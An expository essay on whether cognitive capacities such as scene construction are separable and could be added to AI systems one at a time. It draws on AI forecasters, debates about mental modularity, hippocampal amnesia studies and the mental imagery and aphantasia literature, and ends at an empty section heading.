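# Separable modes of thought, and whether AI systems can gain them one at a time

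## The argument for adding modes of thought one at a time

People reason in words, do sums and picture places they have never visited. Each of these is a mode of thought, a way of processing information that serves a recognisable range of tasks. Psychologists call the picturing of places "scene construction". A person assembles remembered or invented elements into a spatially coherent scene and can then inspect it in the mind. Some researchers and writers on artificial intelligence treat such modes as separable. On this view, current AI systems have some modes and lack others, and developers can add the missing ones one at a time. Others doubt that minds, natural or artificial, can be divided so neatly.

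Suppose a friend describes her new living room over the phone. The door is in the middle of one wall, the sofa stands against the opposite wall and faces the door, and the window is on the left as you come in. For someone sitting on the sofa, the window is on the right. To work this out by constructing a scene, a system has to extract the objects and their relations from her words, combine them into a single layout that satisfies all the relations, move its point of view to the sofa, turn to face the door, and find which side the window is on. If she then asks whether the door will hit an armchair when it opens, the system must also fill in details she left out, such as the usual width of a door. A person in a hurry may instead answer the first question with the rule that left and right swap for someone facing the other way, so a correct answer doesn't prove that anyone constructed a scene.

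### What developers have to work with

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers run text through the network in short pieces called tokens and adjust the weights so that it predicts each next token better. When someone uses the finished model, their question enters the context window, the stretch of tokens that the model can take into account at once, and the model produces its answer token by token. A multimodal model can also process images. An extra component turns a picture into rows of numbers, which the network processes alongside those for words, and some multimodal models also produce pictures. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. It usually changes weights that the model's other abilities also depend on, but developers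 can instead attach a small set of new weights, called an adapter, and train only those. In reinforcement learning, a variant of fine-tuning, the model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. A tool is ordinary software outside the network, such as a calculator or a 3D drawing program. The model writes a request in an agreed format, the software carries it out, and the result enters the context window.

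A developer who wants better answers about the living room can therefore train the network on spatial problems or give it a program that models the room's layout and reports the view from the sofa. Either could count as adding a mode of thought, but they require very different things from the rest of the system.

### The four premises

No single author sets out the whole argument. What follows is a reconstruction from several.

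1. The capacity is distinct in function: building and inspecting a spatial layout is a different job from those that the system already does.
2. Developers can build or train the capacity without rebuilding everything else.
3. The rest of the system can use it. The system can tell when a question calls for a scene, hand over the right materials and act on what comes back.
4. Only a few such capacities are missing, so closing the gaps is a matter of near-term engineering.

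Even if picturing a room is a separate task, developers may not be able to build that ability separately. Picturing a plausible living room takes a lot of knowledge about houses, furniture and what people do on sofas, and a scene builder without that knowledge would be of little use for the question about the armchair. Even a good scene builder may go unused, if the language model has a drawing program but answers from a faulty rule of thumb instead. And the claim that few capacities are missing depends on how one counts them and on how hard the hardest one is, since a single gap that nobody knows how to close can block everything that depends on it.

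### Who reasons this way, and how far they go

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, which part of human intelligence AI had most failed to replicate. Karpathy went through the brain part by part and concluded that "not all the brain parts are checked off yet". He thought the transformer, the network design behind language models, was something like a piece of cortical tissue, because it can learn patterns from audio, video or text, and the cortex can also take on new work when experimenters rewire it. He compared the reasoning that newer models write out before they answer to the prefrontal cortex, and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning to the basal ganglia. He saw no obvious counterpart for the hippocampus, a structure important to memory, and no real counterpart for the amygdala, which he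 associated with emotions and instincts, or for various ancient nuclei. He thought engineers could perhaps skip the cerebellum, which may not matter for thought.

Karpathy called such analogies imperfect and was unsure that anyone should try to build an analogue of a human brain. Taken at face value, the checklist supports the claim that there are distinct functions and that some are missing. It doesn't show whether engineers can add them separately, and his own experience suggests that the order matters. At OpenAI he had worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, as part of a project called Universe. He said this came far too early. An agent that presses keys more or less at random hardly ever earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, whose pre-training has already taught it useful ways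 to represent what is on the page. This is compatible with adding capacities one at a time, provided that developers find the right order, but it is evidence against treating them as parts that fit in any order. Karpathy expected the remaining work to take about a decade.

In a February 2026 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly divides cognition into three larger modes. Knowledge reasoning is what language models do after absorbing an enormous amount of text. World sense is a grasp of how things behave in space and time, including how they bounce and flow, and that they continue to exist when out of sight. Systems acquire it more from video and driving data than from descriptions, and scene construction would mostly belong here. Continuous learning is getting better on the job by learning from mistakes. Kelly thinks developers have plenty of knowledge reasoning, a preliminary amount of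 world sense and a serious shortage of continuous learning. He adds that many jobs do not need all three, since driving a car calls chiefly for world sense and answering questions mostly for book knowledge. He thinks mainstream adoption over the following two years depends heavily on how much world sense and continuous learning developers manage to implement.

Kelly stops short of making the whole argument. He does not know whether present neural networks can come to learn continuously or whether that will take new architectures, so he leaves open the possibility that one of his three modes could be a simple addition. *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, an earlier post on his blog The Technium, is harder to reconcile with a short list of modes. There he supposes that intelligence is a compound of perhaps dozens or hundreds of elements, including spatial awareness. He had ChatGPT draw up a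 table of 49, but suspected that many were less distinct than they appeared and that others were missing. He also holds that each element needs the others as part of its identity. If so, it is unclear what it would mean to add spatial awareness to a system that lacks the neighbouring elements. Yet he expects engineers to build thousands of kinds of mind by combining the elements in different strengths, and he does not explain how elements that depend on each other in this way can be mixed so freely.

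*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), written partly in reply to Karpathy, makes the fullest case that the list of missing abilities is short and the work mostly routine. It builds on *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a paper led by Dan Hendrycks with Khoja among its co-authors, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches a well-educated adult across the range of human cognitive abilities. That paper takes ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, weights them equally and scores models on each. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%. Khoja and Hiscott sort the remaining gaps by whether closing them requires ordinary incremental engineering, a "standard breakthrough" the size of the first reasoning models in 2024, or a paradigm shift like the pre-trained transformer. They put vision, hearing, speed, working memory and confident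 false statements under ordinary engineering. They think long-term memory storage, on which both models scored zero, needs a standard breakthrough, and that nothing needs a paradigm shift.

Much of Khoja and Hiscott's evidence consists of rising scores. On part of SPACE, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o of May 2024 reached 43.8% and GPT-5 of August 2025 reached 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. Those figures are now old, but even if models have kept improving, a rising score shows only that they got better at a kind of task, not that a developer added a part. Khoja and Hiscott partly concede this when they discuss intuitive physics, where the best models of the time did only slightly better than chance. They expected improvement there because general progress tends to lift many abilities together. That may well be a sound reason for optimism, but it isn't evidence that capacities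 can be added one at a time, since they could all improve quickly together without any of them being separable.

A visual reasoning test of the kind found in IQ batteries gives better evidence that modes of thought are distinct. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given verbal descriptions of the problems than when given the images. Khoja and Hiscott infer that the models' weakness is in perception and the reasoning is largely sound. This is plausible, but whoever writes the description has already decided which features of the picture matter, and that decision may be part of the reasoning.

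*A Definition of AGI* also warns about inferring a model's capacities from its results. It uses the term "capability contortions" for cases where a model relies on a strong ability to cover for a missing one. The chief example is memory. Developers offer very long context windows, so the model seems to remember, though it has stored nothing that will last beyond the session. The paper envisions a roughly modular remedy, an adapter that keeps adjusting the model's weights as experience comes in. Karpathy suggested much the same idea. In the living room, the rule that left and right change places is a small contortion of this kind, because it gives the right answer for the window but doesn't help with the armchair.

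Someone can list faculties without accepting the argument. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind also divide general intelligence into ten faculties, but they do so to measure progress. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Oran Kelly, 2026) announced the scheme together with a public competition to build the tests. Faculties can be measured separately even if they depend on each other, just as physicians measure pulse and blood pressure separately although both depend on the heart. A list can also support the opposite forecast. In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard names six things that AI lacks: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Bouchard regards each as an unsolved problem of basic science on which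 language models have made no progress, and concludes that nobody can say how long the solutions will take. Several of the six are also hard to imagine as additions. Reliability, for example, is a quality of everything a system does, so it is not obvious how it could be added as a separate part.

Forecasts that AGI will arrive soon don't need the argument either. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) grants for the sake of discussion that AGI requires a discovery as large as the transformer or even deep learning, and reasons from the spacing of past discoveries that another could still come within a few years. It doesn't assume anything about which capacities are missing or whether they can be separated. A reader can therefore reject the four premises without refuting everyone who expects rapid progress.

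### Four senses of "separable"

Evidence that a capacity is separable often concerns a different kind of separateness from the one that a developer needs. The word has at least four senses in this debate:

- the capacity occupies its own tissue in a brain, or its own units in an artificial network;
- it does its own job;
- it varies independently across individuals, so that a person, a patient or a model can be strong in it and weak in others, or the reverse;
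- developers can engineer it independently, building or improving it while the rest stays as it was.

An ability can vary independently of others and still share brain tissue with them. Some people with brain damage can no longer recognise faces but are otherwise cognitively normal. Yet the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex once thought to be dedicated to recognising faces, is also active when people perceive cars and birds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, revised 2025). Broca's area, which textbooks long identified with speech production, also plays a part in recognising actions and imagining movements.

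Parts can be separate and still be hard to engineer independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of lungs. A person's two lungs are in different places, but evolution cannot easily change the number of lungs alone, because that number depends on the same genetic and developmental mechanisms as the left-right symmetry of the whole body. Similar constraints seem to prevent evolution from enlarging one area of the brain without affecting others.

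Engineers do not have to work through embryos, so the comparison applies only in part. It fits fine-tuning fairly well, because changing shared weights can unintentionally disturb other abilities. It fits an external drawing program badly, because the program shares no weights with the model. Whether scene construction is separable in the engineer's sense may therefore depend on the method used. Either way, a patient who has lost one ability and kept the rest is evidence about how individuals vary, and we would need a further argument to draw conclusions about what a developer can build.

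### Modules, strict and loose

Philosophers and psychologists have disputed a closely related question since 1983, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor published *The Modularity of Mind*. Engineers ordinarily use "module" for a component with its own job and limited exchange with the rest of the system. Fodor used the word more narrowly and listed nine marks of a module: domain specificity, mandatory operation, limited access by the rest of the mind to the intermediate steps, speed, informational encapsulation, "shallow" outputs that carry no elaborate theory, a fixed neural basis, characteristic patterns of breakdown, and a characteristic pace and order of development. A system qualifies if it has most of these to an appreciable degree, with encapsulation counting most.

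Domain specificity means that a system can answer questions about only a narrow class of inputs, as a system for colour perception or for parsing sentences does. Informational encapsulation means that the system can use only its input and its own stored information, not whatever else the person knows. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because their arrowheads point in different directions. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal, because that knowledge does not reach the system that produces the appearance.

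Even perception does not fit this description well. People who see a mouth form "ga" while they hear "ba" often hear "da", so vision affects what they hear. Defenders of Fodor can reply that speech perception is one encapsulated system with two kinds of input. That reply is less convincing for the illusion in which a single flash accompanied by two beeps looks like two flashes, since no single system would plausibly process both flashes and beeps.

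Scene construction is a poor candidate for a module in Fodor's sense. The listener does not imagine the friend's living room automatically, the way he understands a sentence he hears, and he can draw on anything he knows about doors, sofas or the friend to imagine it. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular and that general reasoning was not. Scene construction's poor fit with his definition does little to weaken the argument, because a strictly encapsulated scene builder could not consult the rest of the system's knowledge and would need every relevant fact in its input.

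Evolutionary psychologists have worked with a looser notion and applied it much more widely. According to the "massive modularity" thesis, the whole mind consists of modules, including the parts that reason and plan. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that natural selection would have favoured many specialised systems, because these solve the recurrent problems human ancestors faced, such as finding food and mates, faster and more reliably than general systems do. The philosopher Peter Carruthers gave the thesis its most developed defence in 2006, and to make it plausible he dropped most of Fodor's criteria, including encapsulation. His modules are roughly systems that can fail on their own and whose inner workings are closed to the rest of the mind. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), loosen the notion further and require only functional specialisation. They complain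 that critics keep refuting Fodor's criteria even though no supporter of massive modularity defends them.

On a definition as broad as Barrett and Kurzban's, scene construction may well count as modular. It follows almost automatically that it has a distinct function, but not that it can be built independently. Carruthers did argue for something like independent building. He reasoned that because complex organisms evolve step by step, they must consist of parts that selection can alter separately. This applies the developer's premise to evolution, and the lungs are a counterexample. The philosopher Richard Samuels raised a different objection to Cosmides and Tooby's argument. He said that a few general problem-solvers with access to a library of specialised programs might do as well as a large collection of specialised devices. A language model that calls on tools looks much like this arrangement.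 Developers can extend the system by adding to the library, but the general problem-solver still has to choose the right program and give it the right input.

Supplying the input may be the harder half. Barrett and Kurzban point out that a specialised system can process information only in certain formats. For example, a system that estimates how many objects are present needs an earlier process to have divided the scene into objects. In an AI system, the same issue arises at the interface, the form in which two components exchange information, which may be text, code, images or the network's internal activations. The friend on the telephone supplies sentences, but a drawing program needs objects with sizes and positions. Something has to convert one into the other, and if the language model puts the window in the wrong wall during that step, the drawing will be wrong even if the drawing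 program works perfectly.

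## How people construct scenes, and what brain damage shows

*Deconstructing episodic memory with construction* (2007), by the neuroscientists Demis Hassabis and Eleanor Maguire, breaks scene construction down into several operations. Much of the dispute over the human evidence is about which of these operations a given injury disrupts. Hassabis and Maguire were then at University College London, and Hassabis later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

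A listener who imagines the friend's living room has to retrieve some elements from memory, such as roughly how deep a sofa is, how a door swings, and perhaps the light in a room he once rented. The brain stores such information in different areas of cortex, depending on whether it concerns appearance, sound or something else.

He then has to place the elements in one stable spatial frame, so imagining a series of vivid fragments is not enough. If he thinks about the armchair for a while and then goes back to the window, the window should still be in the same wall. If the friend now mentions a piano, he has to find space for it.

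Once he has a stable layout, he can inspect and revise it. To imagine the view from the sofa, he has to convert positions relative to the room (allocentric) into positions relative to a viewer's body (egocentric). If the armchair blocks the door, he can move it in his mind. None of this may have to feel like seeing a picture, since people with aphantasia report having no mental images.

### Patients who imagined fragments

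The brain has two hippocampi, one deep in each temporal lobe. People who lose both to injury or disease usually become amnesic, unable to form lasting memories of what happens to them. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) tested whether such patients could still imagine things that had never happened.

They tested five amnesic men whose damage appeared to be confined to the hippocampus on both sides, and ten healthy men of similar age, education and IQ. An experimenter read out ten short cues. Seven described ordinary settings, such as a tropical beach, a museum, a pub or a forest, and three concerned the man's own future, such as the coming weekend. Participants had to invent something new and describe it in as much detail as they could, with the cue on a printed card in front of them. The experimenter could ask for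 more detail but could not suggest any.

The researchers scored each imagined experience from 0 to 60. The score combined a count of details, the participant's ratings of how vivid the experience was and how present he felt in it, a scorer's judgement of its quality, and an index of spatial coherence. For this index, participants chose which statements fitted what they had imagined, some describing a whole scene and others a collection of separate images. The patients averaged 27.5 overall and the controls 45.1. On spatial coherence, the patients averaged 0.10 and the controls 3.68.

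The counts of details are less clear-cut than the main result. Patients mentioned about three-quarters as many objects and people as controls, but fewer than half as many spatial relations, which fits a specifically spatial loss. However, they also produced only half as many thoughts, feelings and actions. A missing spatial frame might explain that too, if people need a setting before they can imagine what happens there, but a more general difficulty with inventing episodes could also explain it.

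One of the five patients, P01, did as well as the controls despite severe amnesia. Hassabis and colleagues suggested that he had enough working tissue left in his hippocampus to construct scenes. P01 could not remember his own past, so his case counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that the other patients failed only because they could not remember theirs.

A subtler version of that explanation, that people build imagined scenes from parts of different memories, is harder to dismiss. In *It's just your imagination*, by Dobbs and Fenton, André Fenton, who studies the hippocampus in rats, describes trying the museum task himself. He found that he had taken the main hall from a museum in Washington, the artifacts from one in Prague and the light from a gallery in Ottawa. He could honestly have said that he was not recalling an experience, but he was using memories that an amnesic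 patient might lack. The London researchers had tried to rule this out by giving a patient photographs, sounds and smells that suited the scene, and his score did not improve. Fenton pointed out that they had tested only one patient this way.

Later results answer part of the objection. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014), a review by two proponents of the scene construction theory, reports that a new group of amnesic patients with hippocampal damage also produced fragmented scenes. The patients could vividly imagine single objects without a setting. But they could not combine the components of a scene into a coherent whole, even when researchers gave them all the components. This suggests that their trouble was not only in finding material.

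### The shared network, and what it is for

The patients led Hassabis and Maguire to the hippocampus, but other brain areas also help construct scenes. In a companion study with Dharshan Kumaran, they scanned healthy volunteers using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of neural activity. The volunteers recalled recent events from their lives, recalled fictitious scenes they had made up a week earlier, and made up new ones. The researchers then looked for brain areas active in all three conditions.

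They found a network that spans much of the brain. Hassabis and Maguire offer tentative jobs for some of its members:

| Area | Suggested contribution to a scene |
|---|---|
| Hippocampus | binding the elements into one spatial setting |
| Retrosplenial cortex | converting between a layout of the place and a view from one position |
| Middle temporal cortex | retrieving general knowledge |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | supplying details and monitoring how the construction is going |

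The network also included the parahippocampal gyrus, next to the hippocampus, and the posterior parietal cortex. Researchers now often call it the core network. It closely resembles the default mode network, a set of areas that are most active when people lie in a scanner with nothing to do. Zeidman and Maguire (2016), in *Anterior hippocampus*, suggest that the two networks are similar because people at rest often daydream in scenes.

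Randy Buckner and Daniel Carroll had published another explanation for the overlap earlier in 2007. They observed that similar areas are active when people remember the past, think about the future, find their way and work out what someone else is thinking. They proposed that all of these involve self-projection, which means shifting one's perspective from the present surroundings to another situation and relating it to oneself. Hassabis and Maguire argued that scene construction explains more. Imagining a walk through an invented forest engages the same network, even though the walk need not happen at any particular time or have any bearing on the imaginer's life. They expected that replaying a favourite episode of an old television series would engage it too.

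Their imaging study gave a more direct argument by comparing real memories with rehearsed imagined scenes that volunteers found equally vivid. Real memories produced more activity in the anterior medial prefrontal cortex and in two areas towards the back of the brain, the precuneus and the posterior cingulate cortex. Earlier studies had linked these areas to self-reflection and familiarity. If the self and the sense of past time depend on these additional areas, the areas used in both remembering and imagining are unlikely to be responsible for them.

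This is good evidence that Buckner and Carroll's account doesn't explain the whole network, but the task still involved the self. The patients and volunteers imagined the scenes from inside them. In pilot work, the London group tried to get healthy people to imagine scenes as outside observers, but the participants took a first-person view anyway. In practice, it may be difficult to separate placing oneself somewhere else from building the place.

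Hassabis and Maguire argued from these results that remembering one's past, imagining, planning a future event and navigating all rely on scene construction, with other processes added as the task demands. Remembering last Saturday, for example, also requires a sense of self and of time, while finding the way to a restaurant also requires planning.

### The case against

Larry Squire, a memory researcher in San Diego, has long held that the hippocampus is needed mainly for forming lasting memories. Squire, van der Horst and colleagues (2010), in *Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future*, tested five patients with hippocampal damage and one whose damage extended across much of the medial temporal lobe, the region around the hippocampus. The five hippocampal patients imagined future events normally. Maguire's side replied that these five were not really amnesic,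 and Mullally and Maguire note that their memory was only mildly impaired and did not differ significantly from the controls'. The scene construction theory predicts that people who can still remember their own past can also construct scenes, so these patients would not contradict it.

That reply is weaker against *Sparing of spatial mental imagery in patients with hippocampal lesions*, a later study from Squire's group. Its six patients judged whether an arrow pointed to where an object had just been, mentally folded a flat pattern into a cube, and mentally turned tilted letters and digits upright to see whether they were mirror images. They also answered true-or-false questions about how things look and how they are arranged. The patients did as well as the controls on every task, but in memory tests for the items from three of the tasks, they got 60 to 69% right and the controls got 73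 to 83%. The researchers inferred that people can form many kinds of spatial image without the hippocampus, but need it to remember them.

Mentally turning a letter upright is much simpler than imagining a beach, though. The tasks required participants to handle only one or two simple images at a time, and Squire's group agree with Maguire's that the hippocampus may be necessary for more elaborate ones. Maguire's patients could imagine single objects and Squire's could rotate single characters, so neither set of results suggests that hippocampal damage abolishes imagery in general.

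*Memory, scene construction, and the human hippocampus* (Kim, Dede and colleagues, 2015), another San Diego study, tested scene construction itself and boundary extension, the common error of remembering more of a scene than a photograph showed. Proponents of the scene theory had emphasized reports that hippocampal patients make this error less often, and so remember the photograph more accurately than healthy people. They took this to mean that the patients do not construct the space beyond the frame. Kim and colleagues found that their patients performed normally on the spatial tasks and poorly on the memory tasks, and they doubted that the hippocampus and the areas around it play a prominent part in spatial thinking.

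In *Preserved capacity for scene construction and shifts in perspective after hippocampal lesions*, Rungratsameetaweemana and Squire (2018) used a task like the question about the view from the sofa. Participants saw an arrangement of walls and towers from above, then a view from ground level, and judged whether the two showed the same place. Patients with hippocampal damage did about as well as controls, however many walls and towers there were. One patient with much more extensive damage to the medial temporal lobe did badly. This suggests that people can change viewpoint without an intact hippocampus and that neighbouring tissue may matter more. The results are weaker evidence about the earlier steps, because participants had just seen the layout and did not have to assemble it from words.

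Squire's group suggest that similar injuries give such different results because the damage had different causes. All four patients who failed in the 2007 study had limbic encephalitis, an inflammation that can affect areas well beyond the hippocampus. P01, who succeeded, had suffered meningitis, and most of Squire's patients had lost oxygen or blood supply to the brain. The patients who could not construct scenes may therefore have had hidden damage elsewhere in the network. This seems to be the most serious problem for the 2007 study, since brain scans can't reliably show whether tissue that looks normal is working normally.

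Maguire's group have instead looked for remaining function in the damaged hippocampus. *Scene Construction in Amnesia* (Mullally, Hassabis and Maguire, 2012) reports that brain scans of P01 showed activity in what was left of his right hippocampus while he imagined scenes. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* (Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis, 2010) describes Jon, who like P01 had lost about half the volume of each hippocampus, though early in life, and could still imagine scenes. Residual tissue may have helped him too. Mullally and Maguire add that people who lost hippocampal tissue in childhood seem to construct scenes with effort, perhaps by drawing on general knowledge, without truly visualising them. Squire's group are sceptical that the residual tissue still works, because post-mortem examination of two other patients whose hippocampi had shrunk to a similar degree showed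 that nearly all the neurons had gone.

Each of these replies is reasonable by itself, but together they make the theory hard to test with patients. If a patient constructs scenes successfully, the theory's defenders can say that the patient has some working hippocampal tissue, has too little amnesia, or used a different method. Sceptics can likewise attribute any failure to damage outside the hippocampus or to poor memory.

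The 2018 review *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* reported only limited evidence that hippocampal damage affects visualisation and memory for visual and spatial material more than other kinds. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, another review from that year, was more favourable to the scene theory but also cited contrary studies. The hippocampus probably contributes to imagining complex scenes, but researchers still dispute whether it supplies the spatial frame or the memories that go into it.

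### What a double dissociation can show

Neuropsychologists have a standard method for using brain injuries to argue that different abilities depend on separate parts of the brain. Suppose healthy people score about 90 out of 100 both at describing imagined scenes and at mental rotation (judging how an object would look after being turned). A patient, Anna, scores 40 on scenes and 88 on rotation. These scores could mean that she has lost a part of the brain dedicated to scenes, but they don't prove it.

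But describing scenes may just be harder than rotation. Both tasks might draw on one general resource. If a healthy brain has 100 units of it, and describing scenes takes 80 while rotation takes 30, an injury that leaves 50 units would produce Anna's scores even if no part of the mind is specific to scenes. Now suppose that another patient, Ben, scores 88 on scenes and 40 on rotation. Loss of a single resource can't explain both patients, because an injury that left Ben too little for rotation would also have left him too little for scenes. Anna and Ben together form a double dissociation, from which researchers traditionally infer that the two tasks depend on at least partly separate parts of the mind.

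Patient cases suggest that mental rotation and memory can be impaired separately. The six people in Squire's imagery study had poor memories but could mentally rotate letters. His group also cites a patient, reported in 1990, who could not do mental rotation after damage where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet, although memory and perception seemed intact.

Scene construction and memory have no equally clean pair of cases. P01 and Jon have poor memories but construct scenes well. The opposite case would be someone who remembers the past richly but can't construct a scene. According to Hassabis and Maguire, remembering the past in detail requires constructing scenes. If they are right, no such person should exist, and we shouldn't expect to find the double dissociation that would separate the two abilities completely.

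Even a double dissociation may not reveal separate modules. The cognitive scientist David Plaut showed this with computer simulations in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995). He examined an artificial neural network, which he had built earlier with Tim Shallice, that read words aloud by way of their meanings. One set of connections led from a word's spelling to a rough pattern of meaning. Another set, the clean-up connections, then moved that pattern towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. The network used the same connections to read concrete words, such as names of objects, and abstract words, but the concrete words had many more features in their meanings.

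When Plaut then removed connections between spelling and meaning, the network made more errors on abstract words than on concrete ones. Concrete words had richer meanings, which often allowed the clean-up process to recover them from a damaged pattern. Severe damage to the clean-up connections had the opposite effect, because the network had come to rely on them more for concrete words. The network had no separate components for concrete and abstract words, although someone who saw only the test scores might have concluded that it did.

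He also found that single lesions could mislead. Lesions of the same size in the same place affected the two kinds of word to very different degrees, depending only on which connections he happened to remove. An unusual patient's symptoms may therefore reflect an unlucky pattern of damage more than a division in the mind. This matters because the literature depends so heavily on P01, Jon and a few dozen others. Researchers who disable units in AI models face the same difficulty.

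Double dissociations still have some value despite the simulations. Plaut's network did contain two sets of connections that did different work, and that difference caused the opposite patterns of errors. But it would be a mistake to name each set after a task. The cases of Anna and Ben show that scenes and rotation don't draw on a single common resource in the same way, but not that either has a part of its own.

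### One function, several parts

A good deal of evidence suggests that no single brain region is dedicated to scene construction. Mullally and Maguire describe a study in which patients with parietal damage and patients with prefrontal damage both had trouble imagining events. Ventromedial prefrontal damage also appears to impair people differently from hippocampal damage. According to the 2018 review comparing the two, patients with hippocampal damage recall general facts about their lives but little detail of particular episodes, while patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage struggle especially to produce whole, extended events.

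The parts of scene construction also have other uses. Zeidman and Maguire show that much the same area, towards the front of the hippocampus and on its inner side, is active when people look at scenes, recall them and imagine them. People also use the general knowledge that a scene needs, such as knowledge about sofas and doors, in conversation and planning.

Scenes may nevertheless be distinctive. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, asked patients with hippocampal damage how events might have turned out differently. The patients could add elements, recombine them and change the order of events about as well as healthy people. If the patients who produce fragmented scenes can still recombine ideas this way, their problem is narrower than a loss of imagination, and may lie in fitting many things into one imagined space.

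So the human evidence supports a modest form of the first premise. Assembling a coherent scene is a recognisable ability, and some people seem to lose it while they can still imagine single objects and reason about alternatives. But it depends on memory, general knowledge, a spatial frame and the ability to change viewpoint, each of which is also used for other things. How much a developer would have to add therefore depends on what the AI system already has. A system with good knowledge of rooms and a reliable way of changing viewpoint might need only a way to hold the objects in a single layout, whereas a system without them would need most of the rest as well.

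## Whether spatial tasks require mental pictures

A listener who has worked out the layout of the friend's living room might have something like a picture of it in mind. Or he might have only a set of facts: the door is in the south wall, the sofa is against the north wall and faces south, and the window is in the west wall. These facts are enough to answer the friend's question, because west is to the right of anyone facing south.

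Propositional reasoning works on descriptions, such as words or logical relations. If it is enough for most spatial tasks, a language model may already have the kind of descriptions it needs, and developers could improve its answers about the layout of a room without adding imagery. Psychologists were debating whether people need mental pictures long before anyone could test the question on a machine.

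### The rotation experiment and the dispute over format

In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed eight adults pairs of line drawings of objects, each made of ten cubes joined in a bent chain. In half the pairs, both drawings showed the same object from different angles. In the other half, the objects were mirror images, so no rotation would make them match. Participants had to decide whether the two objects were the same.

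For matching pairs, the response time rose in a straight line with the angle between the two views. It was about one second when the views were already aligned and at least four seconds when they were 180 degrees apart, which is roughly

T = 1 + θ/60,

where T is the time in seconds and θ the angle in degrees. It made little difference whether the object had turned in the plane of the page or in depth. This suggests that people turn the object gradually in their minds and pass through the orientations in between.

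A computer doesn't have to rotate a shape step by step. If it stores a corner of a flat shape as coordinates (x, y), it can calculate the corner's new position with one formula, (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ), which takes as long for 20 degrees as for 160. But a program could also rotate the same coordinates five degrees at a time, and then its times would rise in a straight line with the angle, as people's do. So Shepard and Metzler's result is good evidence that people rotate things step by step, but weaker evidence that they rotate pictures.

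The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn argued that mental images are picture-like. In his view, each part of a mental image represents a part of the object, and distances within the image represent distances in the world. He and his colleagues had people memorise a map of an invented island and then imagine a speck travelling from one landmark to another. The farther apart the landmarks were, the longer people took.

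Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, believed that mental images consist of descriptions, like the rest of thought. He replied that everyone knows longer journeys take longer, so people asked to imagine a journey will reproduce the timing whatever format they think in. When he asked people to imagine the map but report only the compass direction from one place to another, distance no longer affected their response times.

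Kosslyn's side had a good answer to this. Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker showed people a few dots, removed them, and then asked whether an arrow pointed to where one had been. Nobody mentioned scanning or imagery, yet people took longer to answer when the dot had been farther from the arrow. Later brain scans showed that imagery can activate early visual cortex, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Pylyshyn objected that activity in a map-like area doesn't prove that the brain uses the area as a picture.

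Behavioural experiments may be unable to settle the matter. The psychologist John Anderson pointed out in 1978 that any prediction about behaviour depends on both a mental format and the processes that work on it. Someone who thinks the format is descriptions can therefore usually match the predictions of a picture theory by choosing different processes. Kosslyn and Joel Pearson nevertheless wrote in 2015 of "ending the imagery debate", and took pictures to be the main format for most people.

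### People who report no pictures

Between 1 and 4% of people have aphantasia and report no mental images. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) summarises research in which they do about as well as other people on many imagery tasks, including mental rotation, which suggests that these tasks don't require conscious pictures. In one study by Lachlan Kay and colleagues, people with aphantasia were slower at rotation but more accurate. When Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues had people draw scenes from memory, those with aphantasia remembered less about the objects, but their memory for the spatial arrangement was intact.

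People with aphantasia may use words to solve rotation tasks. They often say they do, and a change of strategy would explain why they are slower. But people are poor judges of how they solve problems, and it is not obvious how anyone would rotate one of Shepard and Metzler's objects verbally.

Another explanation is that people with aphantasia have images without being aware of them. Matthias Michel, Morales and two colleagues compare aphantasia to blindsight, in which people with damage to visual cortex deny seeing an object but can still point to it. If this is right, spatial tasks could still require mental pictures, but the theory would be harder to test because people's reports of having no imagery would no longer count against it.

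The third possibility is that there are two kinds of imagery. Object imagery represents how things look, including their colour and texture, and spatial imagery represents where they are and how they move. People with aphantasia may lack only object imagery. This fits the drawing study well, and also fits patients who lost conscious imagery after brain damage but could still reason about space. Luo, Gao and Deng (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation vs. Rendering Dichotomy*, object that supporters of this view have not said clearly what spatial imagery contains. The philosopher Ian Phillips, for example, describes it as neutral between sight and touch, but illustrates it with people who imagine grasping and turning a shape, which sounds a lot like imagined touch.

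People with aphantasia probably differ from others in more than how they describe their experience. Lorenzatti (2026) concludes in *What is aphantasia?* that studies have found neural differences between the two groups, although it is far from clear what those differences mean. Under all three explanations, people can do many spatial tasks without consciously seeing a picture, but only the verbal explanation implies that they can do them using language alone.

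### Simulating a room without drawing it

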